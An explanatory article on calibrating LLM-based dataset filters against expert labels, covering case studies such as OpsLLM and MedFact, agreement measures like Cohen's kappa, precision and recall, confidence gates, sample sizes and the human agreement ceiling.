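# Using a Language Model to Filter Data, Calibrated Against Expert Labels

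## What is an LLM data filter, and what does it mean to calibrate one?

An LLM data filter is a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, that accepts or rejects each candidate item for a dataset based on written rules in its prompt. The items may be web pages, exam questions, code or examples of good answers, and the finished dataset is usually used to train another model or to test one. Dataset builders use these filters when they have far more candidates than their experts can read.

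Checking every item by hand quickly becomes impractical as a dataset grows. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpsLLM*, needed question-and-answer pairs to train a model that assists the engineers who keep cloud software running. Two experts each spent eight hours labelling the same 1,000 pairs as high or low quality, which comes to about 29 seconds a pair. At that pace, one expert would need about 115 hours to read the 14,431 pairs in the final dataset that were drawn from documents, not counting those the filter removed. That is tedious but possible. *No Shortcuts to Culture* (2026) judged it infeasible to check all 22,164 of its generated questions about Indonesian culture by hand. Web text runs to trillions of words, far too many for experts to read.

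OpsLLM also illustrates the parts of a filter. The 1,000 labelled pairs are its seed set, the small sample that experts label and builders use to tune the filter. The rule set is the written criteria in the prompt, along with any examples. OpsLLM's first rule set had coarse criteria for relevance to software operations, technical specificity and the detail of the answer. Suppose the question in a pair is why a database server keeps running out of memory, and the answer is only a link to a forum thread. A model applying coarse rules might well accept this pair because the topic is relevant, but an expert would reject it. Comparing the model's verdicts with expert labels reveals such cases, and He and colleagues added a rule against link-only answers.

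He and colleagues had their model, Alibaba's Qwen-Max, return a confidence level of High or Medium with each verdict, and they included only pairs accepted with High confidence in the dataset. A rule that uses a verdict only if its confidence passes a threshold is a confidence gate, and the share of items whose verdicts pass is the filter's coverage. The researchers discarded the roughly 6% of candidates whose verdicts had Medium confidence, so coverage was about 94%.

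Calibration also needs a held-out set, which is easy to leave out. This is a batch of expert-labelled items that nobody uses to revise rules or choose thresholds. Without one, builders can measure agreement only on the items they used to fit the rules, so the figure will tend to be too high. He and colleagues stopped revising once the filter was both confident and in agreement with the experts on 95% of pairs, a figure they computed on the seed set itself.

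### Two things called calibration

He and colleagues call their procedure "knowledge calibration". Coles, Schuppli and colleagues (2026) use the word in much the same way in *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps*, their account of Apertus, an open Swiss language model. Volunteers labelled a representative subset of the training data "to evaluate and calibrate candidate models", and the team then chose a classifier based on the open model Qwen3-32B to label the rest. Calibrating a model here means making its outputs agree with human labels. When builders do this by revising the rule set until the outputs match, "rule fitting" is a more exact name.

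Statisticians mean something different. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which she gave a 70% chance of rain. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) carries that sense over to LLM judges, which are language models used to grade or compare texts. (An LLM filter is a judge whose verdict decides what stays in the dataset.) A judge is calibrated in this sense if its stated confidence matches the rate at which it is right:

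P(verdict is correct | confidence = q) = q, for every level q.

This is probability calibration. Expected calibration error is the usual measure of how far a model falls short of it, with zero being perfect. To compute it, one sorts the verdicts into bins by confidence, finds the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of correct verdicts, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more verdicts.

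A filter can have either property without the other. Suppose a filter agrees with the experts on 95 pairs out of 100 but attaches a confidence of 60% to every verdict. Its rules fit well, but its confidence is far too low. Suppose another agrees on only 70 pairs out of 100 and attaches 70% to every verdict. Its probabilities are perfectly calibrated, but its verdicts are mediocre, and a confidence gate can't separate the right ones from the wrong ones because they all have the same score. Wang, Deng and Yang (2026) found something close to this second case in *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*. When they applied standard statistical corrections to LLM confidence scores, most of the methods squeezed the scores into a narrow band around the overall rate of correct answers. The scores were then about right on average but almost useless for telling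 individual items apart.

Wang and colleagues' main audit covered 14 social science measures, such as the politeness or formality of a text, and counted a model's score as correct if it fell within a set distance of the human score. GPT-5-mini's rankings were closest to the human annotators', with a rank correlation of 0.605, but its calibration error was 0.466. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, had a much lower calibration error of 0.180, but its rank correlation was only 0.427. They conclude that how well a model measures does not show whether its confidence can be trusted.

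However, a good part of this gap comes from how the researchers obtained each model's confidence, and less of it from the choice of model. They prompted GPT-5-mini to write its confidence as a number, but took Qwen's from the probabilities it computed for the pieces of text in its answer. When Qwen2.5-7B also had to write out a number, its error was 0.459, about as bad as GPT-5-mini's. Agreement with people and calibrated confidence still need separate measurements, and *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) also treats them as separate quantities.

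Builders who fit their rules and then add a confidence gate rely on both the verdicts and the confidence scores, but the gate doesn't need full probability calibration. It only needs right verdicts to get high confidence more often than wrong ones do. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026), human annotators and an LLM judge both labelled triplets and gave a confidence score for each choice, with 5 the judge's highest. The judge agreed with the annotators 92.8% of the time when its score was 5, and no more often than chance when its score was 2 or 3. Based on this, the authors suggest a cutoff at 5, which can be set without deciding what probability a 5 stands for. They add that the cutoff would probably tilt the data towards easier triplets.

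### Four outcomes

If we take the expert's label as the truth, each item is either good or bad, and the filter either keeps or rejects it, so there are four possible outcomes. *RARE* (Cho and Lee, 2026) gives counts from a real filter for all four. Cho and Lee were building a benchmark, or standard test, for systems that search financial, legal and patent documents. They used an LLM to screen individual facts extracted from those documents, and human researchers then judged 240 of the screened facts by the same rules.

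| | Filter kept it | Filter rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| Good item | 112 | 51 |
| Bad item | 8 | 69 |

Precision is the share of kept items that are good, which in this sample is 112 of 120, or 93%. Recall is the share of good items that the filter keeps, here 112 of 163, or 69%. The base rate is the share of good items in the pool before filtering, here 163 of 240, or 68%.

Cho and Lee report a precision of 57.5% and a recall of 89.6% from the same counts. Both versions are correct, but Cho and Lee treat "fail" as the class to detect, so their precision is the share of rejected items that deserved rejection. Anyone comparing precision figures across papers first has to check which class each figure refers to. The apparent rate of bad items getting through also depends on the denominator. Across this screening stage and a second one for questions, 20 bad items got through, which Cho and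 Lee report as 4.2% of the 480 items in their sample. Users of the finished data see only the 240 items that passed, and 8.3% of those are bad.

The base rate matters because precision depends on it. Let b be the base rate, r the recall and f the share of bad items that the filter wrongly keeps. Then

precision = r·b / (r·b + f·(1 − b)).

A filter that keeps 90% of good items and lets through 10% of bad ones has a precision of 90% if half the pool is good. If only one item in ten is good, every 100 candidates yield 9 good items and 9 bad ones, so the same filter's precision drops to 50%. Precision measured on a seed set will therefore be too high if the seed set has a larger share of good items than the full pool. Raw agreement with experts can also be misleading when most items are good. If 95% of the pool is good, a filter that accepts everything agrees with the experts 95% of the time,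 which is one reason researchers also report chance-corrected measures such as Cohen's kappa.

How the test sample is drawn also matters. Cho and Lee took equal numbers of passed and failed items, so the 68% above describes their sample and may be far from the base rate of their corpus. The 93% precision still applies to the whole corpus because it concerns only the kept items, but recall depends on how much of the corpus the filter kept. With the same error rates among passed and failed items, recall would be about 95% if the filter kept 90% of all facts in the corpus, and about 35% if it kept only 20%.

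### Which error costs more

Cho and Lee's filter removed 69 of 77 bad facts but also discarded 51 good ones. They argue that it is better for a benchmark to exclude some valid content than to retain flawed questions. That seems right, because a flawed question can cause a correct system to be marked wrong in every later comparison, while losing a good fact does little harm when the documents contain plenty more.

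Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026), in *LittleLearner*, pushed the same preference much further. They wanted to train a model only on material within the American elementary school curriculum, so they filtered a huge collection of web pages. On test passages with known grade levels, their pipeline kept about 35% of the elementary material and none of the more advanced material. On a second, external collection, it kept 2.48% of 6,000 advanced passages. They inspected the passages it kept and found concepts that were truly out of scope in only three. As with the easy triplets, strict filtering also changed the kind of good item that survived, since the elementary passages the pipeline kept were shorter and used easier words than the ones it removed.

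Some filters are meant to remove a particular kind of text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text from training data, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, to see whether a model would then fail to learn medicine. Their classifier detects the unwanted text, so recall is the share of medical text it catches. When the classifier is poor, they lower the threshold, which removes more medical text but also more non-medical text.

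*FinerWeb-10BT* (2025) takes the opposite approach. It cleans web pages line by line, and favors passing a low-quality line as clean over labeling a good line as bad. The cleaned text is for general training, where one poor line among billions of words presumably does little harm.

The errors a filter makes by default may not suit its task. In *No Shortcuts to Culture*, the LLM judge agreed with human annotators more closely on acceptable questions than on unacceptable ones. That pattern could be tolerable for FinerWeb-10BT, but anyone who mainly needs to keep flawed questions out, as Cho and Lee do, needs the opposite.

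### Reading every item or labelling a sample

In OpsLLM and Apertus, the LLM reads every candidate. This becomes far too expensive at web scale. Li and colleagues estimated that having an LLM label their whole source corpus would cost about $46 million, even at the prices of Gemini Flash, one of Google's cheaper models. Builders therefore commonly have the LLM label a sample, then train a small, cheap classifier on those labels to handle the rest. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes a well-known case in which Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta, scored 460,000 web pages for educational value. A simple statistical model trained on those scores then filtered 15 trillion tokens (word-pieces) of text.

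In such a pipeline the LLM annotates the data and the classifier filters it. The LLM can disagree with the experts, and the classifier can disagree with the LLM. Rathi and Radford's classifier for whole documents scored 0.94 out of 1 on a combined measure of precision and recall, but it was scored against labels from another model, Claude Sonnet 4, so the score doesn't show how well it matches expert judgement. In *Judging Quality Across Languages*, Ali, Brack and colleagues (2025) checked both stages against human labels they had collected for 511 documents. They used the labels first to choose the LLM annotators and later to test the small filtering models.

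### Origins

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang et al., 2023) was the first systematic study of language models as judges, though it used them to compare chatbots rather than to filter data. Excluding ties, GPT-4's preferences between two answers matched those of human experts 85% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%. Agreement rose from 70% to nearly 100% as the gap in quality between the two chatbots widened, so the 85% figure is partly due to easy comparisons.

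Others were already using model scores to choose training data. *Textbooks Are All You Need* (June 2023) had GPT-4 rate about 100,000 code files, out of more than 35 million, for their value to a beginner, and trained a classifier on the ratings. The paper described this as a way to avoid tedious human annotation. A month later, in *AlpaGasus*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT score 52,002 training examples for accuracy from 0 to 5, and kept the 9,229 that scored at least 4.5. They chose that cutoff from a histogram of ChatGPT's scores and had no expert labels to show whether an example scored 4.5 was in fact accurate.

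## How does a complete pipeline go from expert labels to a filtered dataset?

He and colleagues describe OpsLLM's pipeline from the first expert label to the finished dataset. They gathered text about running cloud software from websites, software manuals, the programmers' forum Stack Overflow and six open datasets. An automated tool turned the web pages and manuals into question-and-answer pairs, and the filter then selected which pairs to keep.

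Another 596 training examples bypassed this filter. To make them, the researchers deliberately caused failures in a demonstration online shop and had a model explain each failure from the system's records. They could check these explanations because they knew the true cause of each failure. They had no known answers for the pairs taken from manuals and forums, so they used expert labels instead. Across both kinds of data, they started with 65,753 samples and ended with 15,027, or about 23%.

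### Labelling the seed set

He and colleagues drew the 1,000 seed pairs by weighted sampling, choosing how heavily each source would count, but they don't report the weights. Two experts labelled every pair independently under the first, coarse rule set and settled their disagreements by discussion. Each expert spent eight hours labelling, one hour on cross-checking and discussion, and one hour on consistency checks and documentation, so the seed set took 20 person-hours.

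The experts' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. This presumably describes their labels before the discussion, since they had no disagreements afterwards. A kappa of 0.89 means that the experts gave the same label to 94.5% of the pairs if half the pairs were good, or to about 96% if only 23% were. The researchers' target for the filter was 95%, so they wanted the model to match the labels the experts settled on about as often as the experts had first matched each other.

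### Verdicts and new rules

Qwen-Max then judged the same 1,000 pairs. The instructions allowed High confidence only when the model could give a clear rationale grounded in the rules. Confidence in OpsLLM therefore roughly records whether the model found a rule that seemed to settle the case, not how likely the verdict is to be right. So adding a rule can raise the model's confidence even on pairs where the rule leads to the wrong verdict.

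After each pass, the researchers inspected the pairs on which the model had low confidence and those it had accepted although the experts had labelled them low quality, then used them to make the rules more concrete. Besides the ban on link-only answers, they added a requirement of "linguistic consistency", which presumably rules out, say, an English question with a Chinese answer. They also added counterexamples to the prompt to clarify rules that were too broad. For instance, a model told to look for detailed answers might have low confidence in a correct answer that consists of a single command. An example of a short answer that the experts approved would help it classify such cases.

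### What the stopping rule requires

The researchers repeated this cycle until the filter met the following condition on the seed set:

(1/N) · Σ 1[ŷᵢ = yᵢ and cᵢ = High] ≥ 0.95

Here N is the number of pairs, ŷᵢ is the model's verdict on pair i, yᵢ is the expert label and cᵢ is the model's confidence. The bracket equals 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. The left side is the joint agreement rate, the share of all pairs on which the filter is confident and its verdict matches the expert label.

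With 1,000 pairs, at least 950 must meet both conditions. A correct verdict with Medium confidence counts as a failure, just as a confident mistake does, so the two kinds of failure share an allowance of 50 pairs. The joint rate is also the product of two simpler figures:

joint agreement = coverage × conditional agreement

Conditional agreement is the share of High-confidence verdicts that match the expert label. The more Medium verdicts a filter gives, the more accurate its confident verdicts have to be.

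| Medium verdicts | Coverage | Confident mistakes allowed | Conditional agreement needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50 | 95.0% |
| 20 | 98% | 30 | 96.9% |
| 40 | 96% | 10 | 99.0% |
| 50 | 95% | 0 | 100% |
| 60 | 94% | cannot pass | cannot pass |

A rule based on conditional agreement alone would be looser. With 60 Medium verdicts, a filter could make 47 mistakes among its 940 confident verdicts and still reach 95%. It could even reach 100% by giving confident verdicts on ten easy pairs and Medium on everything else. The joint rate prevents this, so it is a good choice for processing a whole corpus without human help.

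However, a joint rate of 95% doesn't mean that 95% of the kept pairs are good. Suppose that 230 of the seed pairs were good, in line with the 23% of samples that survived into the final dataset. If the filter gave no Medium verdicts and made 50 mistakes, all by accepting bad pairs, it would keep 280 pairs, of which only 82% would be good. If it made all 50 mistakes by rejecting good pairs, it would keep only good pairs but lose 22% of the original 230. It would pass the test in either case. He and colleagues write that their final rules ensure "near-perfect agreement" with the experts, but they don't report how many of the remaining disagreements were of each kind.

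### From the seed set to the corpus

Once the filter passed, Qwen-Max applied the final rules to all the unlabelled pairs. The researchers then discarded the Medium cases, about 6% of the total.

That figure doesn't quite fit the stopping rule. A sample with 6% Medium verdicts has a joint agreement rate of at most 94%, even if every confident verdict is right. The seed set must have had 5% or fewer Medium verdicts, and probably had fewer, since exactly 5% would have allowed no confident mistakes. The filter therefore seems to have been unsure more often on the corpus than on the pairs used to tune it.

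The gap could have several innocent explanations. "About 6%" could be 5.5% rounded up, which would shrink the gap to half a percentage point. Chance could also account for a small gap. If the true rate were 6%, a simple random sample of 1,000 pairs would contain 50 or fewer Medium cases about one time in ten, though 40 or fewer less than one time in a hundred. The weighted sampling may also have contributed. Suppose the filter gives a Medium verdict to 3% of pairs from manuals and 9% of pairs from forums. A corpus split evenly between the two would have 6% Medium verdicts, while a seed set with 70% of its pairs from manuals would have 4.8%. Finally, "the total" may mean only the accepted pairs, in which case the 6% is not the rate for the whole corpus.

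Overfitting is the more worrying explanation for the gap. The researchers looked for seed pairs with low confidence and changed the rules to handle them, so the Medium rate should fall further on those pairs than on pairs they never saw. The gap is in that direction, but it is too small to distinguish overfitting from the other causes. It is mildly reassuring that the filter's confidence held up so well on new material, though the Medium rate doesn't measure whether its accuracy held up equally well.

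The researchers also chose to discard the Medium cases, which made up six percent of the 65,753 samples, or about 3,900. One expert could have read these in roughly 32 hours at the pace of the seed labelling. Sending uncertain cases to a person, known as escalation, would have saved the good pairs among them. But the researchers already had some 14,000 accepted pairs, so they may reasonably have decided that the extra ones weren't worth the time.

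### The mistakes nobody inspected

He and colleagues list two groups of pairs to inspect, but neither includes good pairs that the filter confidently rejected. These mistakes count in the stopping formula, so a filter that made more than 50 of them on the seed set could not pass. If it made 50 or fewer, nothing in the described procedure would lead anyone to look at them.

This tends to make the rules stricter. A reviser who sees a bad pair that got through is likely to add a prohibition, which can also exclude good pairs. The ban on link-only answers is probably safe. A broader ban on answers that rely on outside documentation would remove some poor pairs, but also some excellent ones that cite the manual. The reviser would notice that fewer poor pairs got through but wouldn't see the excellent ones that were lost.

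Mistaken rejections could do more damage on the full corpus, because most of it was removed. If the filter caused the entire drop from 65,753 samples to 15,027, and 6% were Medium cases, it confidently rejected about 71%, or some 47,000 samples. He and colleagues don't break the losses down by stage, so the real number may be lower. But if 5% of 47,000 rejections were mistaken, the filter would have thrown away more than 2,300 good pairs, about one for every six document pairs in the finished dataset. A builder who only wants clean training data might accept that, but it would still be useful to know which kinds of good pair were lost. Reading a hundred or so confident rejections would be an easy way to start finding out.

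Without a held-out set, a revision that scores well by chance can also end the process early, since the process stops as soon as the score on the seed pairs reaches the threshold. The counterexamples may add to the problem. He and colleagues don't say where these came from, but if any came from the seed set, the model was later judging pairs whose correct labels were already in its prompt.

Splitting the seed set would have avoided most of this without any extra labelling. The researchers could have revised the rules on 700 pairs and kept the other 300 for a single test at the end. At 95% agreement, that test would have had a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points.

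### Evidence on the finished filter

He and colleagues report no such test, and no comparison between models trained on filtered and unfiltered data. They did test the trained models on 500 questions held out from training, but these questions came from pairs that had passed the same filter. If the filter tends to accept some kind of flawed pair, the test will contain that flaw too. The test was also very easy. Qwen2.5-14B, the open model on which they built the middle-sized OpsLLM, scored 97.2% before any extra training and 98.4% after it.

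On OpsEval, an outside benchmark that is more informative about the models, training raised the largest model's score from 76.8% to 88.7%, but the smallest model's only from 66.1% to 66.3%. These gains include the effects of the documents, the conversion into questions, the filter and a later stage of reinforcement learning, so they can't be credited to the filter alone. The researchers removed each of the five data sources in turn to see what it contributed, but they didn't remove the filter and train on everything in any of these experiments.

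They did check a different model against experts, a small one that scores the reasoning in fault diagnoses. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.88 with those of two experts on 200 examples. At the seed-set pace, one expert could have labelled 200 of the filter's verdicts on the corpus in a little over an hour and a half.

According to the paper, the final rule set is in the project's public code. The page for an early version of He and colleagues' code repository describes a dataset of 19,232 records and compares the trained model's answers with two other models' answers. The page doesn't include the filter rules, a held-out test or a comparison with unfiltered data.

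### MedFact: voting models and retrieved examples

*MedFact* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that tests whether language models can find factual errors in Chinese medical writing. It began with 27,116 texts from a commercial partner's medical encyclopedia, question-and-answer pages and forums. A filter discarded texts that were too simple, too specialised or malformed. Human annotators, not the filter, judged whether a text was medically correct.

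Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, voted on each text, and the majority decided. A four-to-three vote had the same effect as a unanimous one. The models agreed fairly well, with a Fleiss' kappa (a chance-corrected measure of agreement among more than two raters) of 0.75, but they might all be wrong in the same way about what counts as too simple.

In each of three rounds, medical experts reviewed a 5% sample of the filtered data, and the team added the texts that the models had misclassified to a database of labelled examples. In the next round, the models' prompt for each new text included the most similar expert-labelled example for each of the three criteria. The database grew from 412 examples to 624.

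OpsLLM turns a mistake on one pair into a written rule that applies to every pair, whereas MedFact keeps the correction as an example and includes it in the prompt only when a similar text comes up. MedFact's method spares the experts from having to explain their reasons, and one odd case is less likely to distort verdicts on unrelated texts. But the prompt differs from text to text, so there is no single list of rules that an outsider could read and criticise.

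The filter became much stricter as the rounds went on:

| Round | Share of pool accepted | Texts accepted (approx.) | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.69% | 18,355 | 69.72% |
| 2 | 37.00% | 10,033 | 84.37% |
| 3 | 23.62% | 6,405 | 96.40% |

The final agreement rate is high, but its meaning depends on which texts the experts reviewed. He, Huang and colleagues don't specify whether "filtered data" refers to the texts the filter kept, the texts it removed, or both.

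If the experts reviewed only texts the filter kept, then 96.40% is the filter's precision, and about 230 of the 6,405 texts kept in the last round were unsuitable. About 12,800 of the 18,355 texts accepted in the first round (69.72%) would then have been suitable, compared with about 6,200 in the last. Unless the experts' standards changed between rounds, the final filter rejected more than half of the suitable texts that the first version had accepted.

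If they reviewed only removed texts, 96.40% of the rejections were correct and about 750 suitable texts were lost. The figure would then not measure the quality of the remaining texts.

Either the experts did not review a random sample of the whole pool, or they became stricter between the first and last rounds. In the last round, the filter accepted 23.6% of the pool and disagreed with the experts on 3.6%, so if the sample was random, at most 27.2% of the pool was suitable. In the first round, the filter accepted 67.7%, so by the same standards it wrongly accepted at least 40% of the pool. Agreement in that round could then have been no higher than about 60%, but the reported figure is almost 70%.

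In MedFact, the experts' corrections from each round went into the prompt for the next. If the team drew a new sample each time, the MedFact figure is still better evidence than OpsLLM's 95% in one respect, because the texts in the last sample had no part in shaping the filter they were used to test. He, Huang and colleagues don't say whether the samples overlapped, or whether the experts could see the models' verdicts while reviewing, which might have nudged them towards agreement. OpsLLM avoided this second problem because its experts labelled the seed pairs before the model judged them.

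Letting an unsuitable text through the filter also mattered less in MedFact, because experts read the accepted texts afterward. Three licensed medical professionals annotated all 6,405 of them, and after further automated steps medical professionals reviewed what remained, leaving 2,116 texts in the benchmark. They could catch unsuitable texts that the filter had accepted but could not recover suitable ones it had rejected. MedFact reports that the mix of medical specialties in the benchmark is consistent with that of the original 27,116 texts, so the losses don't seem to have fallen mainly on one field. OpsLLM describes no comparable reading of its 14,431 document pairs, so any bad pair that the filter accepted with High confidence probably went straight into the training data.

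## How should agreement with experts be measured, and how much is enough?

OpsLLM aimed for 95% agreement, and MedFact reached 96.40% in its last round. These figures are hard to interpret on their own, because a filter can agree with experts on more than 90% of items and still let through a large share of the bad ones.

Suppose experts have labelled 1,000 items, 900 of them good and 100 bad. A filter keeps 890 of the good items and 40 of the bad ones. Its percent agreement, the share of items on which it matches the experts, is (890 + 60) / 1,000 = 95%. Its precision is 890 out of 930, or about 96%. Yet it lets through 40% of the bad items. Even a filter that accepted everything would agree with the experts on 90% of the items.

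### Correcting for chance

Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that two raters would reach by luck:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement, and Pₑ is the agreement expected if each rater assigned labels at random at their usual rates. The experts call 90% of the items good and the filter keeps 93%, so Pₑ = 0.90 × 0.93 + 0.10 × 0.07 = 0.844. With an observed agreement of 0.95, kappa is (0.95 − 0.844) / (1 − 0.844), or about 0.68. For the filter that accepts everything, Pₑ is 0.90, the same as its observed agreement, so its kappa is 0.

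Scott's pi uses the same formula but computes Pₑ from the two raters' pooled label rates. In the example, 91.5% of all labels are "good", so Pₑ = 0.915² + 0.085². Pi suits interchangeable raters, such as two annotators from the same pool, whereas Cohen's kappa suits two particular raters whose label rates may differ, such as a filter and an expert.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

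α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between labels on the same item, and Dₑ is the average disagreement between labels drawn at random from the whole set. Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing labels, so it is the practical choice when several experts have each labelled part of the data. It can also treat a 4 and a 5 as closer together than a 1 and a 5. In the example, all three measures come to about 0.68, so the choice between them matters little for one filter and one set of expert labels.

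### When kappa misleads

Kappa depends on the pool as well as on the filter. Here is the same filter, still keeping 98.9% of good items and 40% of bad ones, in three different pools:

| Good items in pool | Agreement | Kappa | Precision | Bad items kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 79.4% | 0.59 | 71.2% | 40% |
| 90% | 95.0% | 0.68 | 95.7% | 40% |
| 99% | 98.5% | 0.44 | 99.6% | 40% |

The last row shows the kappa paradox, in which agreement is very high but kappa is low. When nearly all items have the same label, Pₑ is close to 1 and the formula's denominator is tiny, so a few items can change kappa a lot. For example, in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), which tests whether coding agents overstep their limits, Gemini-3-Flash's kappa with human annotators was 0.85 on one type of violation but −0.01 and −0.02 on two others that were rare. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of legal reasoning,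 one rating had a kappa of −0.11 although the raters agreed exactly 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point.

A kappa near zero alongside high agreement can be an artefact of how rare violations are, but it also occurs when the judge misses nearly all of them. If the sample contains only three or four violations, it is too small to tell which explanation is right, and the remedy is to label more of the rare items.

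Some researchers use measures that skewed labels affect less. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa for this reason and reports raw agreement, PABAK (prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa) and Gwet's AC1. *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026), whose model accepts or rejects articles for a literature review, reports PABAK and AC1 alongside kappa. These two measures have a serious drawback for filters, because they give a useless filter a high score. With two labels, PABAK is 2Pₒ − 1, so it is 0.90 for the filter in the example and 0.80 for the one that accepts everything. AC1 is 0.94 for the first and 0.89 for the second.

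Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of good items a judge gets right and the share of bad items it gets right. The filter above scores (98.9% + 60%) / 2, or 79.4%, in all three pools, and accepting everything scores 50%. They are mainly concerned with judges used to compare how often different models do something. If a judge keeps a share r of good items and f of bad ones, the share it keeps from a pool with a base rate b of good items is f + (r − f)·b. The measured difference between two pools is therefore the true difference multiplied by r − f, known as Youden's J, which is 0.59 here. Balanced accuracy is (J + 1) / 2, so it ranks judges in the same order as J. For a data filter, I would still put the two rates first, since they show which kind of mistake the filter makes.

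Verbal labels for kappa add little. The filter that lets through 40% of bad items has a kappa of 0.68, which is "substantial" on the scale that the statisticians J. Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed in 1977. They called values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect", and they acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary. The labels are still common. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), for example, describes one judge's kappa of 0.68 as substantial and another's 0.56 as moderate.

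### Scores and cut-offs

When a model gives scores, builders often report how well those scores correlate with expert scores. Correlation measures whether the two sets of scores rise and fall together, but a filter also has to put items on the correct side of a cut-off. Suppose the builder keeps pages that score at least 4 out of 5, and the model always scores a page one point lower than the experts do. The correlation is perfect, but the filter rejects every page that the experts scored 4.

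Lowering the cut-off to 3 would fix that case. A harder case is a model that easily separates very bad pages from excellent ones but orders those in the middle almost at random. Its scores can still correlate highly with the experts' scores because of the extremes, even though its decisions near the cut-off are little better than guesses. Builders can catch both problems by converting the two sets of scores into keep-or-reject decisions and comparing those.

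### How many items to label

An agreement rate from a sample is an estimate of the rate on the whole pool. If a filter agrees with the experts on 95 out of 100 randomly drawn items, the 95% confidence interval for the pool's rate runs from about 89% to 98%. With 950 out of 1,000, it runs from 93.5% to 96.2%. Ten times as many labels make the interval only about a third as wide. These are Wilson intervals, which work better than the textbook plus-or-minus formula when a rate is close to 0% or 100%.

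The interval for kappa is much wider. With the proportions in the worked example, it runs from roughly 0.60 to 0.76 for 1,000 items and from 0.42 to 0.94 for 100 items, a range that spans "moderate" to "almost perfect" agreement.

The share of bad items kept is harder still to estimate, because only the bad items in the sample count toward it. A sample of 1,000 with 100 bad items, 40 of them kept, gives an interval from 31% to 50%. A sample of 100 with 10 bad items, 4 of them kept, gives an interval from 17% to 69%, which is too wide to be of much use. When bad items are rare, builders can have experts label extra items from the group the filter rejected, where most of the bad ones should be. They then have to weight the results by the shares of the pool that the filter kept and rejected.

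All these intervals assume a random held-out sample, so they don't apply to OpsLLM's 95%.

### The human ceiling

Experts disagree, which limits how well any filter can score against them. The human ceiling is the rate at which qualified experts agree on the same items. Suppose each expert is wrong on 10% of items, independently of the others. Two experts then agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of items, and even a perfect filter would agree with each of them on only 90%. If builders revise the rules until the filter matches one of these experts on 95% of items, the filter must be reproducing some of that expert's mistakes.

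The ceiling is also easy to misuse. Builders often measure how well the filter agrees with the majority vote of several experts, then compare that figure with the rate at which individual experts agree. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found that when human raters disagree, scoring against pooled labels often makes LLM judges appear to match or surpass humans. The same arithmetic shows why, since a majority of three such experts is right on 97% of items. A filter that is wrong 10% of the time, as often as each expert, would agree with that majority on 88% of items. It would appear to beat the 82% ceiling by six points although it is no better than any of the experts.

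*Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of comparison. LLMs and human annotators extracted details from research papers about how the studies used human annotation. Gemini-3.1-Pro matched the labels the annotators settled on after discussion 79.9% of the time, while the annotators had matched each other 79.2% of the time. The model matched the annotators' original individual labels 74.8% of the time, but its alpha on those labels was 0.602, slightly above the annotators' 0.585. Whether the model reached the human ceiling therefore depends on the measure.

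When experts disagree because one overlooked something or the rule was vague, discussion can settle the label and may improve the rule. Discussion is better than a vote when one expert has spotted a subtle error that the other two missed. Builders still need to keep the original independent labels to compute the ceiling.

In other cases both verdicts are defensible. One expert may reject a correct but very short answer that another would keep, and the rules may give no reason to prefer either verdict. Forcing a single label adds noise to the test. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) found that the judge picked by common validation methods performed 34% worse than the one picked by a method that allowed for several correct ratings. For a filter, experts could mark such items "either", and builders could count both verdicts as correct. Dropping the items would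 make the filter look better than it will be on the full pool, which contains many such items.

### Can LLMs stand in for the experts?

Hojel, Pust and colleagues (2025), in *Essential-Web v1.0*, used LLMs instead of people as the reference. Their dataset contains 24 trillion tokens of web text, with each page labelled in 12 categories such as subject and quality. To justify using LLMs, they had two groups of three people each label half of a set of 1,150 documents in four of the categories. Each person agreed more with both Claude Sonnet 3.5 and DeepSeek-V3 than with anyone else in their group. Kappa averaged 0.46 between people (range 0.38 to 0.54) and 0.64 between a person and a model (range 0.48 to 0.74).

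To interpret these kappas, suppose each annotator either recognises the right label or guesses at random, in proportion to how often each label is used. The kappa between two annotators is then the product of the rates at which they recognise the right label. A kappa of 0.46 between people implies that each person recognises it about 68% of the time, and a kappa of 0.64 between people and models implies about 94% for the models. The two models should then have a kappa of about 0.89 with each other. The actual kappa was 0.81, so the fit is rough, but there is no sign that the models share quirks that people lack.

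The result is therefore decent evidence that the LLMs were more reliable than one more annotator of the same kind would have been. But the "right" label in this model is only the one that people and LLMs tend to converge on. If they all mistake confident writing for deep reasoning, the mistaken label counts as right.

The human annotators may also have been a weak standard. Hojel and colleagues don't report the annotators' expertise, and the annotators' average kappa of 0.46 is far below the 0.89 between OpsLLM's two experts. The 0.46 looks even weaker because annotators could give each document up to two labels per category, and any shared label counted as agreement.

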